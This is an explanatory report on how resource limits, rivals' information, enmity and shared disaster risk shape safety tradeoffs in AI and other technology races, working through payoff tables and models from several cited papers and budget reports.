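# How resource limits shape safety tradeoffs in great-power technology races

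## What a technology race is and which resources limit it

A technology race is a contest in which being first to a technology is worth much more than being second. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to put a man on the Moon, and many officials in Washington believe that the United States and China are now racing in artificial intelligence (AI). Safety becomes a concern when the technology could cause a disaster, meaning an accident or loss of control that harms all the racers, whoever caused it. Each racer has limited money, skilled people and time, and it cannot use the same resources both to prevent a disaster and to get ahead.

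In a technology race, nobody yet knows how to build the technology or when it will work, and the runner-up may get little. A race to build more of a known weapon is different. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany both knew how to build battleships and competed over how many to have, and a fleet one ship smaller than its rival was still nearly as useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, describes how one team modelled a technology race by taking the fear of a rival's power from the study of nuclear arms races, and the uncertainty and the advantage of moving first from the study of patent races.

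Racers are also uncertain about the danger. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021) points out that engineers may know the accident rate of a mature technology but not that of one still in development. Racers therefore know least about what could go wrong during development, when they are in the greatest hurry.

### Speed against safety

A laboratory that spends a month testing a new system delays its release by that month, and the chips running the safety tests cannot train the next model at the same time. Safety investment is any use of resources that makes a disaster less likely, including testing, research on safeguards and delay. The safety-performance tradeoff is the degree to which this investment reduces speed or capability.

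Scharre gives the military example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, which had taken priority over finishing the tests. Limited resources can thus compromise safety even when no foreign rival is close behind.

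The tradeoff is steeper in some cases than in others. Commanders want weapons that work, and Scharre notes that armed forces often accept equipment that is bigger, heavier or harder to use because it is sturdier. Up to a point, then, a safer system is also a better one. The choice becomes hard when further testing would still reduce the risk but the delay might let a rival get ahead.

### Why both sides may hurry

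Suppose that two states, A and B, are building the same dangerous technology, and each can either hurry or take care. Winning is worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. If both move at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. A state that hurries against a careful rival wins nine times in ten, so the race has high decisiveness, meaning that a lead in performance strongly raises the chance of winning. But each state that hurries also adds ten percentage points to the probability of a disaster in which each state would lose 250, which lowers the expected payoff of both by 25. These invented numbers give the following expected payoffs.

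| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | A: 50, B: 50 | A: −15, B: 65 |
| A hurries | A: 65, B: −15 | A: 0, B: 0 |

A does better by 15 if it hurries, whatever B does. It gets 65 instead of 50 if B is careful, and 0 instead of −15 if B hurries. B has the same payoffs, so both hurry. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither state can gain by changing only its own choice. Both get 0, although each would get 50 if both were careful. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

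A rushes partly because it ignores the 25 in expected disaster damage that its haste imposes on B. Economists call such harm to others an externality. If A counted B's 25 along with its own, the expected damage would total 50, more than the 40 A gains from a better chance of winning, and A would take care.

The result depends on the numbers. If each state lost 500 in a disaster, A's own loss from haste would be 50, and both states would take care without a treaty. Much of the argument about real races is about which numbers to use.

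### Scarcity, price and spending caps

A resource limit is any bound on the money, computing power, skilled people, electricity or time that a racer can use. In AI, much of the attention goes to compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run their models. A resource may be limited because it is scarce, because it is expensive, or because a rule caps its use. Each kind of limit can lead the same racer to act differently.

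Price is the easiest to put into the table. If the extra chips for a hurried programme cost 20, haste brings 15 minus 20, a loss of 5, and each state chooses care just to save money. This works only if the higher price falls on haste. Testing an AI model also takes chips, so a developer who pays more for every chip may cut back on tests.

Under scarcity, a state cannot obtain more money or chips in time, whatever it offers. To go faster, it must take engineers, chips or months away from some other use, and testing is an obvious candidate. The reward for hurrying may be as large as before, but the state can now hurry only by leaving things out. A severe enough shortage stops it from hurrying at all.

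A spending cap is a ceiling that rivals agree on or that somebody imposes. The resources exist and the racers could afford them, so the cap works only if the parties comply and trust each other to comply. Suppose A suspects B of a breakout, a secret advance in breach of the agreement. A then expects a payoff of −15 from being careful and 0 from hurrying, and the cap gives it no reason to hold back unless breaking it carries a penalty. A cap also limits only the resources it covers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) predicts that better algorithms will in the long run let developers build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, on widely accessible hardware. If so, a cap on chips alone would restrain developers less each year.

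### Companies and states

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, describes two AI races, one between about five American companies and another between the United States and China. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race between states began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. On that view, the actual race is between companies, mostly based in the United States, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as people do.

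A finding about companies may not hold for states, mainly because companies have a government above them. Scharre draws a comparison with financial markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes and regulators have responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast. Great powers have no such regulator and would have to agree on any similar restraint among themselves. Rendall and colleagues also think regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a state, but that this is much harder between states.

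Companies and states also race for different prizes. Companies measure success in revenue and market share, according to *AI and Arms Races*, from the policy institute CEPA. A state may fear for its security if a hostile power wins. A racer's enmity towards a rival is how bad that rival's victory would be for the racer, compared with a disaster. There is no reason to expect the same enmity between two software firms as between two nuclear powers. A model of firms competing for customers may therefore understate the risks a government would take. It may also overstate them, because a government could lose its whole population in a disaster, while a firm can ignore most of that loss when it decides what risks to take.

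The levels affect each other, and competition between states can become a reason to loosen the rules for competing firms. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration set out to remove regulatory barriers to innovation by American companies on the ground that the United States is in a race for global dominance.

### The dispute over the label "arms race"

Scharre denies that there is an AI arms race. His first objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon, and that most of its uses are civilian. He grants that countries may be in a technology race to adopt it across their economies.

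Scharre's other objection is that military spending on AI was far too small for an arms race. He uses the definition of the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 described an arms race as simultaneous, abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic politics. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation normal, while in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected defence policies, and Scharre writes that the United States and China arguably meet these two conditions. One estimate put American military research and development on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 percent of the budget and spoke of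 an "adoption competition", in which the winner is the organisation that learns to use the technology.

The figures show that military AI was a small item, but not that it was growing slowly, and Wallace's test measures growth. For 2027, the Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion, 42 percent more than the year before, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request for a single office that tests and evaluates autonomous systems grew much faster, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, or about 240 times as much. The administration also wanted $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* (2026). That is about 3 percent of the whole request.

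Congress has not yet appropriated the money, however. The administration had hoped to pass the infrastructure money and $53.6 billion for drone production through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill contains $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, MeriTalk reports. On 5 December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the reconciliation bill was probably dead, though the White House still hopes to reach $1.5 trillion by other means, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* (2026). If Congress withholds the money, it will have capped spending on only one side of the race. Even the full sum would not by itself show that this is a race under Wallace's definition, which requires a matching surge on the other side and rivalry as its cause.

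Most scholars hold a view close to Scharre's. Hatz finds that they tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI has so many uses, but agree that the competition could include an arms race in military applications.

Those who still see arms-race dynamics put less weight on budgets and more on how rivals react to each other. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) concede that Scharre's objections carry weight. But they argue that when one state demonstrates a new capability, its rivals feel pressure to match it, and each response can harden the other side's view of the threat. They add that arms races have coincided with war most often between states that were already rivals, as the United States and China are. They expect the racing to intensify, and they think a resulting rise in the risk of great-power war is plausible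 but possibly modest.

Scharre accepts much of this but prefers to call it a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978 as a situation where many of the ways one state makes itself safer make others less safe. If one army automates its decisions to gain speed, its opponent may have to do the same to keep up, and both may end up with less control over their own forces. Armed forces afraid of falling behind may also field AI before they have finished testing it. Neither danger requires defence spending to grow by 10 percent a year, so whether the label is correct matters less for safety than one might think.

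Rendall and colleagues warn that superintelligence could lead to an arms race. Some writers believe that the first state to build it could dominate the world, and that possibility alone could create an intense security dilemma. The racing states would then have less time to make the technology safe and would divert resources from safety research. However, Rendall and colleagues also find that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were racing to superintelligence, and that Washington's repeated loosening of its chip export controls does not look like consistent racing either.

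The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, rejecting the word "race" as well as "arms". They argue that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader often helps its competitors advance. When OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret. But the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. If that pattern holds, being first is worth only a little more than being second, and AI doesn't meet the definition of a technology race. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. They also accept that an AI able to improve itself might give its owner a lasting lead, though they doubt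 that the gains would compound fast enough.

The dispute depends on this point, which nobody can yet settle by observation. Meanwhile, governments act on their own estimates of the prize. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that in military AI "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose aims do not quite match those of its users. A state that believes this will assign victory a high value in its own version of the table, whether or not that value is right. Its rival sees the investment and may raise its own estimate. Talk of a race can therefore help to start one. Such talk also has effects at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that policymakers and industry leaders, especially in the United States but also in China, invoke the arms race to argue against regulating AI.

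## How the prize for coming first lowers safety

In the example of two states racing to build the same technology, each could only hurry or take care. Real developers can choose anything in between, and how much care they give up depends partly on what they stand to gain by coming first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models this choice for teams, either companies or states, trying to build the first powerful AI. Later researchers have extended and disputed the model.

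### Trading safety for speed

Each of n teams has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level matters, because the other teams never finish their AIs.

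A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's win.

Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, so μ measures how far apart the teams' capabilities tend to be. When μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety because capability usually decides the race. The teams are almost equally capable when μ is close to 0, so the one that skimps most on safety wins.

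In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Teams in the same position choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Whenever it wins in place of a rival, it gets s instead of s(1 − e), an improvement of se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

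se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en).

The formula applies when μ is below en. If μ is larger, cutting safety does not pay and every team chooses s = 1.

With μ = 1, two teams at full enmity (e = 1) each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 1/2. Five such teams each choose 1/5, and the risk is 4/5. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to care how safe its own AI would be. A small cut in safety still improves its chances by as much as before. Two teams with an enmity of only 0.5 choose full safety, and the risk is zero.

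The two hostile teams gain nothing by giving up safety. Because both give up the same amount, the more capable team still wins, as it would have if both had been careful. Each team's expected payoff is 1/4, compared with 1/2 under full safety.

The zero risk at lower enmity should not be taken literally, because in this model a team can always achieve complete safety and knows what it must give up to do so. Nobody can do that with a technology still in development. The model is more useful for showing whether risk rises or falls when enmity or the number of teams changes.

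The model also leaves out budgets. Each team is assigned a level of capability and chooses only how much of it to give up for safety. Teams do not hire engineers or buy chips, so the model cannot be used to predict the effect of a spending cap or a higher price. Raising every team's capability by the same amount would not change their choices, because only differences in score affect who wins. Other models let teams buy their inputs.

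### What racers know about each other

Teams usually know something about their own strength. In the second version of the model, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Weak teams take the most risk, since they are unlikely to win otherwise. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The weakest possible team drops safety altogether, and even the strongest chooses only 1/2, no more than if it knew nothing about capabilities. It doesn't choose more because the weak teams' cuts to safety have halved the spread of scores, so a small cut in its own safety now raises its chance of winning by more.

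In the third version, every team knows every capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap of Δ and has chosen safety s. To overtake, the runner-up must lower its own safety below s − Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of at most s − Δ. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e) to it, where e is enmity. These two values are equal at s = Δ/e. If the leader chose more safety than that, the runner-up would gain by overtaking, so the leader goes no higher. With full enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If the gap is large enough, the leader can be completely safe.

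Averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might have, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, teams are safest when they have no information. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information raises the risk, and they call this an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from knowing something true. But risk rises with each step up in information only in the last row. In the middle row, where enmity is lower, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own strength. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception.

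Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that the exception covers much more ground. Their model is about two states, and it adds luck. In the earlier model the higher score always wins, however small the lead. Here a state with score k₁ beats a state with score k₂ with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m is decisiveness. When m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning, hardly better than a coin toss. The same lead gives 65 percent when m is 6 and 88 percent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues' version.

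Public knowledge of where each state stands in the race has two effects. A state that learns it is far behind may stop competing, which makes the race safer. But when two states learn they are close, both have a reason to cut corners. This second effect is severe when the race is highly decisive, because a tiny cut in safety can change the winner. When luck matters more, the same cut barely changes the odds, so close rivals have less reason to make it. Public knowledge can still discourage states that are far behind, which might have gambled under secrecy. In one example with high enmity (0.9), Emery-Xu and colleagues find public knowledge safer than private knowledge below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous just above it.

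The two papers therefore disagree less than their summaries suggest. Armstrong and colleagues studied only the most decisive kind of race, where openness does the most harm. Whether a government should reveal its progress depends on how much of the outcome is luck, which nobody has measured for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that luck matters most early, when nobody knows which approach will work, and that a race becomes more decisive as the remaining steps become clear.

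The model's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well when it would have a weapon. Secrecy had replaced publication, and the United States later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. The timing fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which gave it a separate reason to hurry, and scientists had calculated before the test that Teller's fear was improbable.

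The missile race of the 1950s is used as an example of the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up, which supports the idea that a state hurries when it thinks it is losing. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Yet it kept building after it knew it was ahead, and had built more than 1,000 by 1965, so mistaken beliefs cannot explain most of the build-up. The number of missiles is also weak evidence about accidents, which are the risk in the model.

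Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example because both states run dangerous tests along the way. Both states are then less careful, because caution slows a state as much as before but reduces the danger less, since part of it now comes from the rival. With two ignorant states, full enmity, μ = 1 and no luck, safety falls from 1/2 to 1/4 if both states' precautions count equally, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent.

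Budgets are fixed in this model too. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this by saying that technology races are usually too short for a state to increase its whole military budget by much. But spending on a single technology can grow quickly. They report that spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product by 1944. They also propose a model in which states choose how much to spend and whether to enter the race.

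### One rival or many

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually mean more danger. With full enmity and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50 to 80 percent if nobody knows any team's capability, and from 67 to 83 percent if everyone knows every team's capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capabilities differ widely. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

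Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that the loss of safety comes from going from one developer to two. In the model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe happens if any developer crosses a threshold whose location nobody knows. A developer without rivals wins whatever it does, so it has no reason to take that risk.

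Two developers may take a large risk even for a small prize. Suppose that winning is worth only a tenth of what each would lose in a catastrophe, and that the risk rises linearly as restrictions loosen. If a developer whose restrictions are 5 percent looser than its rival's wins 54 percent of the time, the equilibrium risk of catastrophe is about 7 percent. If it wins 81 percent of the time, the risk is about 42 percent. Both developers would be much better off if both kept tight restrictions, but each could then gain by loosening its own a little.

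Adding developers after the second reduces the risk. In the less decisive of these two examples, it falls from about 7 percent with two developers to 6 percent with three and just under 5 percent with five. Slightly looser safety standards are less likely to put a developer ahead of several rivals than ahead of one, while its own loss from a catastrophe is the same no matter how many others die, as Polborn points out.

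The models' results differ because they make different assumptions about when recklessness harms a team. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's recklessness can hurt it only if it wins, which becomes less likely with every new rival. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes further than the others endangers itself whether or not it wins. Several AI companies already run powerful systems at the same time, which seems closer to Polborn's assumption than to a race where everyone stops after the first success.

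Even so, the case for having more racers is weak. Polborn's result applies to the least dangerous equilibrium, and it requires that no developer value the prize more than it fears the catastrophe. Another equilibrium always exists in which every developer is as reckless as possible, because one developer's restraint is useless if the others show none. A later paper that Polborn co-wrote also reaches the opposite conclusion. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and finds that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk.

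Competition can also delay the release of AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes release AI too early to gain the advantage of being first, but sometimes wait to learn from a rival's experiments. If the second firm can easily learn from the first firm's accidents, coming first is less of an advantage.

### The prize and the harm to others

A racer may hurry because it wants the prize or because others will bear part of the harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with full enmity, the prize is the only reason to hurry. The loser gets 0 whether or not the winner's AI works, so a disaster leaves the loser no worse off. At lower enmity, the winner's carelessness also harms the loser, so both reasons are present.

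The economist Li Gan separates them in a model of three competing AI companies (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026). The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

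In this model, safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower company knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends more months running dangerous systems. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them have at stake. If no catastrophe happens, one company wins a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

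A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough cumulative hazard, which Gan defines as the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. Under a common rule that sets one pace for everyone, a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes 0.25 percent of hazard, enough to make up for receiving the payoff a month later. A company that decides alone counts only the third of the hazard that falls on itself, so it requires three times as much, 0.75 percent. Competition for the prize raises the requirement to 8.3 percent.

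| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Companies decide alone, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing is riskier than the common rule both because the companies compete for a prize and because they ignore some of the hazard that their own research adds. The share of the gap in risk that comes from the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Taking away the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap. If the companies instead start by counting all the hazard they add, while still competing for the prize, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent, and the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. Each cause makes the other worse, because a company that ignores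 two thirds of the harm gives three times as much weight, relative to that harm, to everything it gains from speed, including its better chance of the prize.

Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the three companies from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American AI regulation, rather than estimating them from the behaviour of real companies. Gan also assumed that compute doubles every six months, that racing companies use half of it for capability research, and that the prize makes up half of what the industry has at stake. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose to use half their compute for capability research. The 69-month result therefore depends on all these assumptions, including the 18 months.

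The importance of the prize depends heavily on the assumed danger. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap. Averaged over both orders of removal, the figure is 44 percent, so the harm to others explains slightly more of the gap than the prize does. Below a risk of about 12 percent, the companies would exceed the assumed racing speed even without a prize, so no contest can reproduce that speed. The common rule remains slower and safer than the race at both the 75 and 25 percent risk levels.

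Requiring more safety research still leaves a high risk of catastrophe if companies can set their own pace. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the risk under racing falls from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. If a common rule also set the pace, the risk would be 4.1 percent. The racing companies respond to the safer conditions by speeding up, and they put all their remaining compute into capability research. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

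This result probably overstates how far companies would go. At a 25 percent safety share, the racing companies leave no compute for their customers, which they can do only because the model gives them no income from customers during the race. A real company needs that income to pay for its chips, so it would have to keep serving customers. A safety requirement would then take more compute away from capability research.

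Voluntary restraint by a single company also does little. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three. Like Armstrong and colleagues, Gan also finds a higher risk with more companies. The risk is 53 percent with two companies and 81 percent with four or five, assuming that the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of companies.

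Openness can remove both causes, but only if companies reveal more than who is ahead. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead of the others. Each company's research would also speed up all of them and add to their shared danger, so each would weigh the full hazard against its own gain. In Gan's model, the companies then voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. Delaying publication or keeping some research secret would restore part of a company's head start. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also use the published findings.

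## Whether fear of a shared disaster slows the racers

Racers might slow down for fear of causing a disaster that would ruin them along with everyone else. In the Cold War, fear of retaliation gave both superpowers a reason not to strike first. Some researchers who model the race to AGI find that racers ignore the risk of a shared disaster however bad it would be, while others find that the risk could make a pause serve each racer's own interest. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about whether a racer that holds back makes the disaster less likely or merely leaves a rival to cause it.

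### How the shared loss can cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that are both close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost, I. With probability π the AI works as intended and brings its owner a value, V. Otherwise there is a disaster, which costs each state D. If the loser gets no share of V, the expected payoffs are

going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

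coming second: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them, leaving πV − I. The state therefore gains by going first whenever V is greater than I/π, no matter how large D is.

Suppose that π is 0.8, I is 10, V is 100 and D is 500. Going first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I = 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, and coming second is worth −(1 − π)D = −100. The state deploys at an expected loss of 30 because it would be 70 worse off if its rival deployed instead. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the payoffs would be −930 and −1,000, and the difference would still be 70.

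Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the values of V at which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. In this example the region runs from 12.5 to 137.5. A disaster ten times as bad extends it to 1,262.5, so racing is self-destructive over a wider range. Tan points out that a nuclear standoff works differently because a state that does not strike first can expect peace, so the whole expected loss counts against striking.

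But two states with AGI could also both choose not to deploy it. Each would then get 0, which is better than −30. Tan excludes this by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the state does not. Without that assumption, two states that trusted each other to wait would both wait anywhere in the suicide region, and a worse disaster would give them more reason to wait.

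Tan's result also requires both states' AIs to be equally safe. A state that believes its own AI is safer has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals D times the difference between the two AIs' probabilities of success. If a state puts its own probability at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, the premium in the example is 50. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even a worthless AI to keep its rival from going first. Tan cites the heads of several AI companies who have justified racing this way. By the same formula, a state that thought its rival's AI was safer would have a reason to hold back.

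Tan disagrees with the common expectation that a limited accident, a "warning shot", would make the racers more cautious. The accident may convince both states that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, but the higher D cancels out as before and raises the saviour premium. They could also learn from the accident that their AI is less likely to work. In the example, lowering π from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the minimum value at which they deploy, from 12.5 to 25, but they would still race because V is 100.

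Tan thinks that a warning shot would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance through liability. Only the state that deploys pays a penalty, so the penalty does not cancel out. Under Tan's proposal, a developer would deposit money in advance and lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. A penalty of 2D would make the developer count the harm to both sides. In the example, this penalty is 1,000, and the states would wait until V reached 262.5, the point at which deployment benefits them jointly. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller deposits would still deter some unsafe deployment. However, no authority could collect the money from a great power, so liability suits companies better than the states in the model.

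Rivals could also agree to share the prize, which would make coming second less bad. In the example, the loser's share would have to be about 48 percent to have the same effect as the full penalty.

### Whether the rival will race anyway

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the American research organisation RAND, leaves open whether the rival will race. In its model, two states choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. If either state accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe. A state that keeps to the normal pace has a probability x, less than one half, of beating a rival that accelerates.

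Accelerating improves a state's expected payoff from the race by (0.5 − x)(A − B), whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, accelerating also causes the loss c. If the rival is accelerating, both states will suffer c anyway. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.1, so the gain is 32. When c is below 32, both states accelerate, as in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 50, the payoffs are as follows.

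| | State 2 is careful | State 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 is careful | 60 each | State 1: −22, State 2: 42 |
| State 1 accelerates | State 1: 42, State 2: −22 | 10 each |

Mutual care is now a Nash equilibrium, but so is mutual acceleration. Even if c were 500, a state that took care while its rival accelerated would be 32 worse off than if it had accelerated too. Tan's cancellation therefore appears in the right-hand column, but Tan's assumption leaves out the case in the left-hand column. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the decision before a race begins, and that once the race has begun, each state must expect the other to accelerate.

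Mutual acceleration persists however costly the disaster would be, because a single accelerating state creates all of the danger. In the earlier hurry-or-take-care example, each state's haste added to the risk, so a large enough loss made both careful. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their game would change if two accelerating states created more risk than one.

They also consider a version in which the states choose again each round, both earning returns from lesser advances in AI, until one of them builds AGI. Each state can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates. This threat can keep both careful if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and mutual care earns more per round than mutual haste. The threat is weaker if AGI may arrive soon, because the final prize then matters more. Each state must also be able to detect the other's acceleration, which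 is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and find that a state may want to pause even while its rival races. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety matters. Unlike in that model, a disaster can be worse than the worst possible defeat. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a disaster is worth −C. A state that pauses is completely safe. A state that races and wins causes a disaster 15 percent of the time, an assumed rate based on surveys of AI researchers.

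For two equally capable states, pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W/0.3)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1,

and the better reply to a rival that races if

C ≥ 0.85(W/0.3)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas it only makes the winner depend more on luck. It is the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10. The formulas give these ranges for C, the harm from a disaster relative to the value of a safe win.

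| | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

In the middle column, the outcome depends on trust, as in the RAND model. In the last column, each state pauses whatever the other does. A pause is easier to sustain when luck matters more or the winner's advantage is smaller.

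When one state is more capable than the other, the leader may pause while the laggard races, because the leader would probably win anyway and has more to lose from being unsafe. If W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the capability gap is 0.2, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause.

The last column of the table depends on the questionable assumption that a state can pause and still win. Roussel and colleagues build this into their formulas, though they describe a pause as a temporary halt in development. With a σ of 0.1, a state that pauses wins 18 percent of the time against an equally capable rival that races, and in those cases its restraint prevents the disaster. If a state that had stopped could not win, the risk would be 15 percent whether it stopped or not. The disaster would then have no effect on its choice, as in Tan's model,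 and no value of C would make a state pause alone. The finding that two states can sustain a pause together does not depend on this assumption.

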